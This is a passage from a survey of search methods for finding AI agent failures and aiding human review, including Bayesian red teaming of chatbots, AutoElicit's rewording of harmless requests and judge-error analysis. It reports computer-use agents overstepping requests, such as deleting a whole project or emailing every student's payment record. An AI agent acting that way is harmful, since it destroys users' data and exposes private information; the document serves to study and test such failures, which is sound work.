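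*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that lets the designer judge behaviour that has not happened. ReQueST uses a learned model of the environment to generate trajectories, which the designer labels, and trains several reward models on the labels. It generates four kinds of trajectory: those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, those whose predicted rewards differ most between the reward models, and those least like any already labelled.

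The first kind is useful because reward models can share a mistake. If every model gives a high reward to a robot that waits in front of the fire exit, a search for disagreement will miss this behaviour, but a search for the highest predicted reward may show it to the designer. The designer can also label a collision without anyone causing one. The made-up behaviour can only be as realistic as the learned model, however. The experiments used simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game.

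### Proposing roads on which plausible rewards disagree

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) instead keeps the designer's usual process of writing a reward, finding a situation where it fails, and revising it. Software takes over the second step by proposing the next environment for the designer to look at, so that the failure turns up before the agent is in use.

They tested this with a simplified self-driving car on a three-lane road. The car has to merge into the leftmost lane past two traffic cones and two other cars driving at constant speed. Its reward adds up six weighted features: speed, effort of steering and accelerating, position in the lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to cones, and leaving the road. Each candidate is one of about 274,000 combinations of starting positions for the cars and cones. The final test used 500 combinations drawn at random from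 another 91,000, in which the other cars started closer to the self-driving car and merging was harder.

The software represents its uncertainty with 500 plausible sets of weights, which it updates with the inverse reward design formula each time the designer writes a reward. It then draws 64 environments at random and proposes the one that should reduce the uncertainty most. For example, two sets of weights might differ only in how they trade closeness to cars against closeness to cones. Both produce the same driving on a road with no cones nearby, so the designer's next reward could not show which set is right. If the road has a car on one side and a cone on the other, the two sets produce different driving, and the designer has to decide which is right.

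He and Dragan compared this with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most difficult ones. They defined difficulty as the sum of 1/distance over all the cars and cones, so a crowded road scored high. Simulated designers, working from a known true reward, used each method from six different starting environments. The software's proposals led to significantly better driving in the final test than either alternative, and also better driving than the designer's latest written reward on its own.

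One of its proposals was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the car crashed. The difficulty formula would have rated that road as easy. Crowded roads often produced no failure, probably because the earlier rewards had already dealt with crowding, but the difficulty method kept proposing them. The warehouse designer who starts with heavy loads and fast walkers makes the same mistake of assuming that difficult conditions cause the failures.

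The researchers then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who spent ten minutes learning the features and then wrote rewards over four rounds with each method. This experiment had no known true reward, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, including collisions, speeding, uncomfortable braking and driving in the wrong lane. The rewards written with the software's proposals caused the fewest violations on average.

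The experts also rated how well the car drove on each proposed road. On some of the roads where they rated the driving worst, the car broke none of the seven rules. On several of these, it narrowly avoided a collision. A search for rule violations would have skipped these roads, although they are where a designer has to decide how close the car may come to a collision.

This is some of the best evidence that a search can help people write a better objective, but it comes from one small driving task. The method also needs a very fast simulator. With 500 sets of weights and 64 environments, each proposal requires about 32,000 planned trajectories. That took four minutes here because the computer could plan hundreds at once. At ten minutes a run, one proposal for the warehouse would take 222 days, so a designer would need a surrogate to predict most of those runs.

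All 500 sets of weights use the same six features, so they can differ only in how much weight they give each one. If the designer dislikes something that none of the features measures, comparing the sets won't reveal the gap on any road, though the designer may notice it while watching. At that point, He and Dragan let the designer add a feature. The software then has to go back over every earlier reward and recompute the weights.

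### Learning a rule from accepted and rejected runs

A designer may know which runs are acceptable but be unable to write the rule in temporal logic. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, recover the rule from yes-or-no answers. Their software lists every formula up to a certain length that agrees with the answers so far. It picks two of these, a working hypothesis and a rival, and finds a run that satisfies only one of them. The designer accepts or rejects that run, and either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas. If no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent and the software drops the rival without asking the designer.

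In Roy and Huang's example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants every pickup to be followed by a delivery before the next pickup. At one point, the software hypothesises only that every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery. It shows the user a run in which the robot picks up twice and then delivers. The user rejects this run, which the hypothesis allows, so the hypothesis is wrong.

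The same approach could settle the warehouse designer's rule about close passes. "Never pass within half a metre" and "never pass within half a metre at more than walking pace" agree on nearly every clip, but only the first forbids a slow pass at 0.45 metres. The designer could choose between them by judging a clip of such a pass, which is quicker than judging two formulas.

The experiments used simulated users who always answered correctly. There were 36 target rules, 20 on arbitrary sequences of events and 16 in four small simulated worlds. After ten initial runs were labelled, the software needed an average of 6.2 more answers for arbitrary sequences and 2.5 in the simulated worlds, even with up to 5.1 million formulas on the list. When it compared its hypothesis with every remaining rival, it always found a rule equivalent to the target.

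The software needed fewer answers from the designer in the worlds because it could ignore runs that can't happen there. It then treats two rules as the same if they differ only on impossible runs. This is fine unless a change to the warehouse layout makes one of those runs possible.

Users can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". In the robot example, this hint reduced the total number of answers from 20 to 16. Across the experiments, correct hints saved up to 16%. If the software uses a hint only to decide which formulas to compare first, a wrong hint just wastes some questions. Using the hint to exclude formulas is riskier, because a wrong hint can exclude the true rule.

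One wrong answer is more serious, because the software deletes every formula that contradicts it, including the right one. The search also requires a rough estimate of the target rule's length. In the experiments, the length limit was always one step above the true length.

The designer can check the final rule on fresh runs chosen at random. If it agrees with the designer on all *P* of them, then with 95% confidence it is wrong on at most about 3/*P* of such runs. Agreement on ten runs would only rule out an error rate above about 30%, while agreement on 100 would lower the limit to about 3%. The review budget therefore limits how far anyone can trust a learned rule, however well the software chose the questions used to learn it.

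### Keeping the designer in charge

One objection to this approach is that if the software decides what to test and what to ask, the designer may end up just answering questions. In the 2022 study of interaction techniques, 40 novice designers tuned a way of selecting objects by touch in three dimensions, with or without Bayesian optimisation to propose the next design. Those who had the optimiser explored more of the possible designs, reached better ones and reported less mental effort, but they also felt less creative and less in charge.

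The study concluded that this kind of optimisation can help novices where a sense of control isn't critical. Reviewing an agent is a different task, because the designer judges behaviour instead of inventing it, but feeling less in charge could still matter. A designer who expects the software to find the problems may stop asking what it hasn't looked for. Experienced designers also have more to lose than novices if the software doesn't let them follow their hunches.

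A search can let the designer choose some of the tests with little loss. A Gaussian process can learn from any run, whoever chose it, so the warehouse designer could pick ten of the 50 scenarios and leave 40 to the software. The designer could also veto a proposed test or mark a region as already understood. The designer's judgement may be poor, though, as when Cone and colleagues' manual choices in the aircraft search led them back to unstable settings. Recording who chose each run would let the designer see, after a few nights, whether their own choices or the software's reveal more.

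In a pilot for Dennler and colleagues' study, people wanted to return to motions they had seen earlier, so the researchers added a box for a favourite to the interface. They also added a button that showed the motion the software currently predicted the person would like best. In the warehouse, a similar button could play the clip that the software predicts the designer will find most worrying. If the designer finds it harmless, they know at once that the learned score is wrong.

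### Inconsistent answers and changing criteria

The preference model treats every inconsistent answer as noise of a fixed size, so it assumes that a large difference in value makes a pair easy to judge. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people are also unreliable when two options are so different that they have no common basis for comparison. In their model, each person has an ideal point, and the noise in judging an option grows with the option's squared distance from it. If A and B are the squared distances of options a and b from the ideal, then

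chance of preferring a = logistic((B − A) / (σ₀ √(A² + B²)))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. The example below assumes a σ₀ of 0.3 and a hypothetical designer whose ideal distance between robot and worker is 1.1 metres. The software currently estimates this distance at 1.0 metre, so it shows the designer pairs of clips with distances on either side of that.

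| Distances in the two clips | Chance that the designer picks the one nearer the ideal |
|---|---|
| 0.99 m and 1.01 m | 71% |
| 0.8 m and 1.2 m | 95% |
| 0.1 m and 1.9 m | 73% |

The software therefore shows the designer the middle pair. In the last pair, the agent is dangerously close in one clip and wastefully far away in the other, and the designer dislikes both.

The method learned faster than asking random questions, both on synthetic data and when tuning a simulated robot. The researchers also used the recorded choices of one real person, picked at random from a dataset of text summaries. These experiments tested how quickly the search learns if the noise matches the model, but not whether people become less reliable when comparing very different pairs. That may well depend on the task. For example, a designer can easily choose between a near-collision and a robot that merely takes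 too long.

A simpler precaution is to repeat a few pairs with the clips in the opposite order. A designer who gives their usual answer 90% of the time will agree with themselves on 82% of repeats, and one who does so 70% of the time will agree on 58%. The software can set σ from the rate of agreement instead of guessing it. Repeats use some of the review budget, so it makes sense to save them for answers that would redirect the whole search.

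Early and late answers may also disagree because the designer's standards have changed, for instance after an accident at another warehouse. The methods in this section mostly assume that standards stay the same. Parashar and colleagues state this as an explicit condition, and He and Dragan treat each revised reward as new evidence about a single, fixed true reward. If the designer gives 30 answers under the old standard and 5 under the new one, the model will fit the 30 and treat the 5 as mistakes.

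Roy and Huang's method sometimes detects that the designer has changed their mind. If the designer rejects a run they accepted last week, no formula fits both answers, so the list of formulas becomes empty. But if the two answers concern different runs, a formula may fit both without matching either the designer's old standard or their new one.

The designer could date every answer and give old ones less weight, but that would also weaken answers that still hold. Repeating a few old questions is a more direct way to test whether the designer's standard has changed. It probably has if the new answers differ consistently, for example if the designer now always judges close passes at speed to be the worse option, because random noise would change answers in both directions.

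SEED-SET makes such a change easier to handle because it uses two separate models. The robot has not changed, so the model that predicts gaps and speeds is still valid, and only the model of the designer's judgement has to be refitted from scratch. Fifteen comparisons between 20-second clips would take the designer about ten minutes, while rerunning the 50 scenarios would take another night.

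## Searching the behaviour of language-model agents

The software could measure how far apart two warehouse scenarios were because each had a load, a walking speed and a moment when the worker stepped out. A request typed to a language-model agent has no such settings. The number of possible requests is also unlimited, and the score usually comes from another language model, called a *judge*, which reads what the agent did and rates it.

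### Turning texts into coordinates

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists, so a Gaussian process can take these numbers as inputs, as it did load and walking speed. Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose "tidy up the project folder" gets (0.9, 0.1), "clean out my workspace" gets (0.8, 0.2) and "email the invoice to Sam" gets (0.1, 0.9). With a squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.5, the first request has a correlation of 0.96 with the second and 0.08 with the third. If the agent deletes something important after the first request, the surrogate will predict trouble from the second and hardly change its prediction for the third.

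Suppose "clean out my workspace but delete nothing" gets (0.8, 0.25). Its correlation with the first request is 0.94, so the surrogate predicts almost the same danger, even though "delete nothing" should rule it out. An embedding captures what a text is about better than the small differences in wording that can determine what an agent does. It also leaves out the files and web pages the agent encounters during the task.

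It is also hard to turn an embedding back into text. The surrogate might predict the highest score at (0.5, 0.5), but there may be no sensible text with that embedding. The search therefore needs either a fixed pool of texts or a language model to write new ones.

### Bayesian red teaming

*Red teaming* means trying to make a system misbehave. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced Bayesian optimisation to the red teaming of chatbots in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. Their method, Bayesian red teaming, starts from a pool of texts that people or language models have already written. A classifier scores the chatbot's reply to each text from −1 to 1, and a reply scoring above 0 counts as offensive.

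The software first sends some texts at random and fits a Gaussian process to their embeddings and scores. It then chooses further texts by their expected improvement in

value = offensiveness of the reply − λ × word overlap among the finds

The overlap term discourages near-duplicates by measuring how many words and word pairs the successful texts share. The software can compute it exactly, so the surrogate only has to predict offensiveness. During the search, the software adjusts λ according to how varied the successful texts are.

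Lee and colleagues modify expected improvement by capping earlier scores at zero when they set the value to beat. One extremely offensive reply can't raise that value above zero, so a milder one can still count as an improvement. Without the cap, the search would look for ever more offensive replies; with it, the method is closer to active search.

In a second version, the software also replaces a few words in the texts. One Gaussian process predicts which text would give the worst reply after editing, and another chooses the edit. The table shows the number of offensive replies per 100 queries to BlenderBot, an older chatbot, with a limit of 20,000 queries per method.

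| How the texts were chosen | Machine-written texts | Casual chats | Chats meant to provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.8 | 1.1 | 25.2 |
| Bayesian search | 10.3 | 4.3 | 50.2 |
| Most offensive texts first | 7.8 | 4.8 | 57.2 |
| Bayesian search using the texts' offensiveness | 12.4 | 4.8 | 57.5 |
| The same, with word edits | 41.2 | 45.0 | 66.4 |

On the machine-written texts, random testing needed about 125 queries for each find, Bayesian search needed about 10, and Bayesian search with edits needed between two and three. But on both sets of chats, sending the most offensive texts first did about as well as a Bayesian search that had the same information. Rude texts tend to get rude replies, and the surrogate added little beyond that pattern.

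Lee and colleagues also removed the offensive texts from two of the pools, leaving the cases a designer is less likely to think of. On the machine-written pool, random testing found 0.6 offensive replies per 100 queries, sorting found 3.1, Bayesian search 6.4 and the version with edits 15.6. On the casual chats, sorting and Bayesian search both found 3.4 and the version with edits found 21.2. Much of the method's advantage therefore came from the edits, which produce texts outside the original pool.

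### Using results from earlier models

Earlier models' responses to a text can also supply its coordinates. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use records of such responses to set the mean and kernel of a Gaussian process before the new model has answered anything. They call this a pre-trained Gaussian process.

Suppose four earlier models have answered three questions. The first two models failed A and B but passed C, and the other two did the reverse. Each question starts with a predicted failure rate of 0.5. The covariance is 0.33 between A and B, and −0.33 between A and C. If the new model fails A, and the noise variance is 0.1, the prediction for B rises to 0.88 and the one for C falls to 0.12, regardless of how the questions are worded.

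If no model has answered a question before, ProEval uses a text embedding instead. It can also train a small neural network on past results to adjust the embeddings, so that distances between questions better reflect which questions the same models fail.

ProEval estimates the overall failure rate by averaging its predictions for all the questions, including those it has not asked, a method called *Bayesian quadrature*. Counting only the failures among the questions it asked would give a biased rate, because those questions were chosen deliberately. ProEval next asks the question that would most reduce the uncertainty of the average. As in the air-combat searches, the software can plan a whole batch before it receives any answers.

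For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rival methods needed 8 to 65 times as many questions to get within one percentage point of the true failure rate. Most of the improvement seems to come from the earlier models' results. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning, the researchers limited each method to 1% of the questions. Plain random sampling missed the true rate by 6.2 percentage points on average. Adding the pre-trained Gaussian process to random sampling cut the error to 1.5 points, and choosing the questions instead of sampling them randomly cut it to 1.1.

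The savings depend on relevant records from earlier models. For benchmarks on which no earlier model had been tested, the version with unadjusted text embeddings did worse than random sampling on three of nine datasets. Records from models that fail in different ways can also make the surrogate less accurate, and in one analysis a poor choice of earlier models raised the error up to 100-fold. ProEval therefore groups models by their past results and uses only records from the new model's group. If that group has fewer than three models, ProEval gives no estimate.

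To find failures, ProEval applies a different rule to the same surrogate. It keeps the questions for which

predicted failure score + β × standard deviation ≥ threshold

and asks the most uncertain of these. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three questions have predicted scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. With β at 0, the 0.9 and 0.6 questions qualify, and the search asks the 0.6 question because it is less certain. With β at 1, the 0.3 question qualifies as well, and the search asks that one.

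The software can also give a language model the highest-ranked questions as examples and ask it to work out what they have in common and write a harder one. Another version assigns each new question a topic to keep the questions varied. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash failed. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new questions, and the surrogate used unadjusted text embeddings.

| Where the questions came from | Reasoning | School maths |
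|---|---|---|
| Existing questions, at random | 17% | 7% |
| Existing questions, chosen by the surrogate | 48% | 30% |
| New questions, no examples | 30% | 7% |
| New questions, random examples | 22% | 6% |
| New questions, examples chosen by the surrogate | 40% | 28% |
| The same, with an assigned topic | 26% | 31% |

Replacing random examples with the surrogate's choices nearly doubled the failure rate on reasoning and more than quadrupled it on maths. The writer and the form of its instructions stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the surrogate helps. Assigning topics was less successful on reasoning, where the failure rate was lower than that of a writer with no examples.

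These tests are single questions, so they give little evidence about long tasks in which an agent's early actions affect what happens later. In a separate experiment, adding the model's written reasoning to the embeddings made the estimates of the failure rate more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. But the reasoning exists only after the model has run, so using it can save the work of grading answers but not of producing them.

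### Growing a tree of questions and grouping the failures

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tree of tested questions instead of fitting a surrogate. It starts with questions from an existing benchmark, and a language model writes follow-ups to them. A "macro" step shows the model one example from each group of questions tried so far and prompts it for a question on a different topic. A "micro" step changes details such as names or quantities but keeps the topic. The model can use web search and run Python code to construct questions and check the reference answers.

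To decide which question to follow up, the software uses an upper confidence bound based on counts:

score = share of follow-ups that failed + β √(ln(visits to parent) / visits to question)

Suppose the parent has had 12 visits. The model failed six of the 10 follow-ups to one question under it, and one of the two follow-ups to another. With β at 0.5, the questions score 0.85 and 1.06, so the search returns to the one with two follow-ups. With β at 0.1, they score 0.65 and 0.61, so it returns to the one with 10. Each result changes the counts only along its own branch, whereas a Gaussian process would also update its predictions for similar questions elsewhere in the tree.

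After the search, ProbeLLM sorts the failures into groups for people to read. The researchers note that embeddings of the questions alone group failures by subject, so two chemistry questions may be grouped together even if the model misread a unit in one and invented a fact in the other. ProbeLLM therefore has a language model describe each error, and it embeds the description together with the question. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups and leaves out isolated failures.

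Another model then summarises each group, using typical failures from the middle of the group and unusual ones from the edge. Each edge case comes with the most similar question that the target model got right. For example, if the target model fails to convert miles to kilometres but can convert metres to kilometres, "cannot convert distances" would be too broad a summary.

With 100 tests on each of five benchmarks, ProbeLLM sorted the failures of Llama 3.1 8B into 19 groups, compared with four for failures on the original benchmarks. Reviewing one example from each group would be manageable but would miss the 37% of failures that belonged to no group (about half for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). A designer would need to read some of these too, since a rare problem may occur only once in a search.

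### Ordinary requests that cause damage

A *computer-use agent* operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to harmless requests that lead such agents to do damage nobody asked for. Running the agent uses most of the resources, so their system, AutoElicit, does much of its work before running it.

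In the first stage, a language model reads a task from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and a description of what is on the screen. It proposes a plausible harm and a slight rewording of the request that might lead to it. Three judge models rate whether the harm is realistic and whether the request still sounds like it comes from a user who means no harm. After several rounds of revision, 361 rewordings of 66 tasks passed.

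The second stage runs the agent. One model summarises the run from screenshots, and another decides whether the agent did something harmful. If the agent didn't, a language model reads the record of earlier attempts and rewords the request again, for up to ten rounds. Each new wording must pass the realism check before the agent receives it.

The researchers first ran each original task five times and kept only those in which Claude 4.5 Haiku did no harm. AutoElicit then reported harm for 72.5% of its starting rewordings in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks involving several applications. These figures include any starting rewording that led to harm at some point in the search, so they do not measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. Learning from the runs was important, since between 69% and 86% of the successes needed further rewording in the second stage.

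In one case, a user asked an agent to email students who hadn't paid their tuition and to include supporting finance documents. The agent attached the full payment record, which showed every student's status. Another agent, asked to clean up untracked files in a project, deleted the whole project because none of its files had been committed. A third, asked to keep a log file up to date, started a background program that would add to the file indefinitely.

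In each case, the user left an obvious limit unstated. The researchers grouped the successful requests automatically, and one recurring pattern was vague clean-up requests that led agents to delete too much. They also ran 117 human-checked requests three times each on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the requests caused harm at least once. A designer could therefore try requests that caused harm with other agents before searching for new ones.

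### When a language model chooses the next test

AutoElicit has no explicit surrogate. The language model reads the earlier attempts and writes the next request, without giving a predicted score or an uncertainty. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri also works without one. One language model converses with the agent and chooses what to try next, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Jones and colleagues say that Petri relies on simulated tools and human-written scenarios, whereas AutoElicit runs agents on a working desktop.

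A language model can invent situations outside the pool and change its approach partway through a conversation. A Gaussian process can't do either by itself, but its uncertainties show the designer which parts of the pool the search has neglected. A language model working alone may keep returning to similar ideas. On reasoning questions, the failures found by ProEval's writer scored 0.57 for variety when it had no examples and 0.95 when it had examples chosen by the surrogate.

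The evidence on which of the two chooses better tests is indirect. ProEval's unguided writer couldn't adapt because it never saw how the target model had answered earlier questions. Lee and colleagues compared their search with a language model trained on texts that had already provoked offensive replies. On the machine-written pool, this model got 12 offensive replies per 100 queries, while a Bayesian search with word edits got 39. The language model's training had used the chatbot's replies to all one million texts in the pool, but unlike the Bayesian search, it didn't learn from new results afterwards.

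Huang, Jiang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with PAIR, in which a language model writes a new question after seeing the target's last answer and the judge's score. On questions based on a general-knowledge benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B got 46% of PAIR's questions wrong and 86% of ProbeLLM's. However, the two methods differ in how they write questions as well as in how they choose what to follow up, and the researchers say PAIR has a different purpose.

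None of these comparisons is a fair test, which would keep the writer, the record of past results and the number of runs the same and change only whether a language model or an acquisition function chooses the next test.

### Finding the judge's mistakes

A search for high scores finds both harmful behaviour and harmless behaviour that the judge has overrated. Suppose the judge's score is the true severity plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A transcript that scores 3 above average has an expected true severity of only 1.5 above average. With a better judge, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected severity is 2.4 above average.

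Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the search can learn the pattern. For example, a judge might flag an agent whenever it opens a file containing passwords, even if the user asked it to. The judge would flag similar requests too, so the results would look the same as if the agent had a real weakness. The single sensor fault in the warehouse also drew the search to similar scenarios, but those turned out to be ordinary.

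Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, and its errors are independent, a search that tries ten wordings has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when all ten runs are harmless. A search that stops at the first flag will then record the false alarm as a success.

In AutoElicit's tests, the automatic judge reported harm more often than human reviewers confirmed it. AutoElicit took the starting requests that had led to the most severe harm with Haiku and used them to search for harm by the stronger Claude 4.5 Opus. In one set of operating-system tasks, the judge reported harm for 93.3% of the requests, but reviewers confirmed it for only 56.7%. In the matching set with several applications, the judge reported 90% and reviewers confirmed 80%. Reviewers rejected a report if any part of the judge's analysis was wrong, including its account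 of what the user wanted, so some rejected runs may still have contained a problem.

People confirmed 79.5% of the flagged runs in the wider sample they checked. They also read 50 runs that the judge had passed and agreed with its verdict on 98% of them. This second check matters because a search guided by the judge steers away from any harm that the judge misses.

ProbeLLM makes the judge's task easier by using only questions with a definite answer. The judge compares the model's reply with a reference answer, and human reviewers agreed with its verdicts every time. But the reviewers found that about 6% of the reference answers were wrong. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 failed 29% of its questions. If 6% of all the questions in that experiment had wrong reference answers and GPT-5.2 answered those questions correctly, about a fifth of its recorded failures would actually be correct answers.

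Four ProEval researchers found a less worrying pattern when they solved 80 of its generated questions themselves. Gemini 3 Pro, which had written the questions, answered eight incorrectly. The target model gave the same wrong answer on five of these, so the software would have missed those failures. It gave a different wrong answer on two, and the right answer with faulty reasoning on one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are underestimates. That fits this sample, but the last case shows that a correct answer can also count as a failure.

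Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. AutoElicit's three judges of wording agreed only moderately, which suggests they differed to some extent. The stricter threshold that Lee and colleagues suggest would remove some false alarms but also discard real but mild cases.

They also suggest having people score a limited number of replies during the search. The warehouse designer already reviews ten clips each morning, and the designer of a language-model agent could review ten flagged transcripts. If the designer finds one harmless, the software can replace the judge's score with the designer's before refitting the surrogate. This lowers the surrogate's predictions for similar requests, so the next search is less likely to return the same false alarm in different words.

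## What people learn from behaviours chosen by search

A varied set of clips is useful only if it gives the designer an accurate idea of the agent. Researchers have tested whether it does by changing which behaviours people see and by showing the same behaviour in different ways.

### Picking the better Pacman

HIGHLIGHTS picks clips from moments when the agent's Q-values, its own estimates of future reward, differ widely between actions. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a situation as

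importance = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

The software plays 50 games of Pacman, keeps the five most important moments and cuts a clip of 40 steps around each.

The researchers trained three Pacman players for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, after which they averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. They then showed 40 people summaries of two players at a time and asked which player they would want to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned 10 cents. Some summaries used clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, some used five random clips, and others the first five clips of play. All had the same format and hid the score, so the experiment tested only the choice of clips.

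People's odds of picking the better player were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the opening clips. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For example, if 60% of people had chosen correctly with random clips, odds 2.4 times as high would mean that about 78% chose correctly with HIGHLIGHTS.

The opening clips were especially misleading when the best player faced the worst. They accurately showed the best player taking more risks early on, but people wrongly wrote that its risky turns would soon end its game.

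A second experiment, with 48 people, added a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new moment only with the most similar one already in the summary. This prevents five near-identical escapes from filling all the places. The odds of choosing correctly between the two weaker players, the hardest pair to tell apart, were 4.2 times as high as with the basic version. The two versions showed no clear difference for the other pairs.

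People often explained their choice by pointing to one clip in which the weaker player got caught. They happened to be right, but one memorable event could as easily have misled them, so Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. In the second experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. The researchers suggest that viewers don't know what a summary has left out.

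These people were choosing between agents, which is easier than working out what is wrong with one. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) used a task closer to the designer's. Its 147 participants studied a summary and then predicted the agent's actions in situations the summary had left out.

The choice of clips can also change people's opinion of the same agent. In the Frogger study, Sequeira and Gervasio asked people how much help each agent needed. The rule that selected the clips accounted for about 33% of the variation in answers for the well-tuned agent and 40% for the long-sighted one, but only 7% for the water-fearing one.

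### Scenarios that separate two robots

HIGHLIGHTS summarises each agent separately, so the clips may not show where two agents differ. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) presents a search for situations in which two agents behave as differently as possible. The agents were three versions of a robot that has to cross a crowd of ten simulated people, saved at different stages of training. Their average rewards were 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5.

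The search controls the crowd, and each robot faces the same crowd movements in its own copy of the simulator. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible crowd movements and returns most often to the branches that have scored well, while still trying others. At each step, the score is the squared difference between the two robots' actions. When a run ends with a robot at its goal, the final score is the squared difference between the robots' final states. For example, if one robot is at (2, 3) and the other is at (5, 7), the squared difference in position is 3² + 4² = 25. The final score is needed because two robots can swerve in opposite directions at every step and still end up in almost the same place.

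The researchers recruited 40 people online and compared the searched clips with clips in which the crowd moved at random.

| | Random crowds | Searched crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Better robot of a pair identified | 54% | 95% |
| All three robots ranked correctly | 30% | 65% |
| Judgements of a pair rated "very easy" | 28% | 56% |

Guessing would get 50% of pairs and 17% of full rankings right, so the random clips hardly helped people compare two robots. The search helped most with the better robots. With random clips, only 35% of people found it easy to tell their middle-ranked robot from their top-ranked one, compared with about 80% with searched clips. The searched clips had no advantage for the middle-ranked and bottom-ranked robots.

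Both kinds of clip were short videos of a pair of robots, so this is good evidence that choosing the scenarios matters. But the search selects scenarios where the two robots differ most. Two robots that are almost equally good on average could look very different in such a clip, and the worse one might do better in it. A warehouse designer could use the search to compare this week's robot with last week's, then run random scenarios to find out which is better overall.

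### Better displays, same missed errors

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues showed people either situations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or situations the agent often met, with or without bars that split each Q-value into parts. In a driving task, the bars might show that an agent expects most of its reward from changing lanes and very little from speeding up. Participants then had to work out each agent's priorities.

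The bars helped more than HIGHLIGHTS did. HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pacman, and combining it with the bars was useful when two agents' priorities differed only slightly. But people were asked what the agent valued, and the bars nearly gave them the answer. The display format also changed, since summaries with bars used still images and those without used videos. The bars also wouldn't show a fault that the reward doesn't measure.

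For computer-use agents, the designer usually reads a long record of actions, text and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such records, with 12 participants in each. In one task, the agent had to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of these, the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only three of the affected participants noticed.

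The researchers next tried three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed for each kind of summary, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

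In the last study, the checklist linked to the relevant parts of the full record. Each person checked four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
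| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed one, 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display didn't help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came from people rejecting two fewer correct answers. People caught errors faster, but they also felt more confident when they missed one. The study had 12 participants, all from one large technology company, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Participants could also use a browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

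This study tests only display, because the researchers chose the records and everyone had to check them, but its result still matters for search. If a search puts eight faulty transcripts in a review set of ten, and the designer recognises faults at the rate found here (13 of 24), the designer will notice only four or five. Choosing what people see may also not help them correct the problems they find. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

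### A hit rate of 30% and a true rate of 2%

Suppose the warehouse search finds 15 close passes in 50 runs. Its hit rate is 30%, but only 20 of the 1,000 scenarios, or 2%, contain a close pass. The hit rate is higher because the software ran scenarios that were predicted to contain close passes, which is a form of *selection bias*. The review set can exaggerate the rate further, since all ten clips may show close passes. A designer who wants to know the true rate has to collect different data or keep a record of how the software chose its tests.

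A separate random sample needs the fewest assumptions. It assumes only that every scenario has the same chance of selection and that the simulator labels each run correctly. But to estimate a rate of 2% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the designer would need to run about 430 of the 1,000 scenarios, which would take nearly nine nights.

The designer can save some of these runs by keeping the search results and sampling only from the 950 untested scenarios. If 100 random runs find one close pass, the estimate is 9.5 close passes among the 950. Adding the 15 already found gives 24.5, or about 2.5% of the list. If the 100 runs find none, the designer can be 95% confident that at most 26 remain, so the true rate is between 1.5% and 4.1%. This assumes that one run shows whether a scenario contains a close pass.

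### Weighting each result by its chance of selection

The software can also correct the bias with weights, provided it picks scenarios at random with known probabilities. Each result gets the weight

weight = 1 / (number of scenarios × probability of selecting this one)

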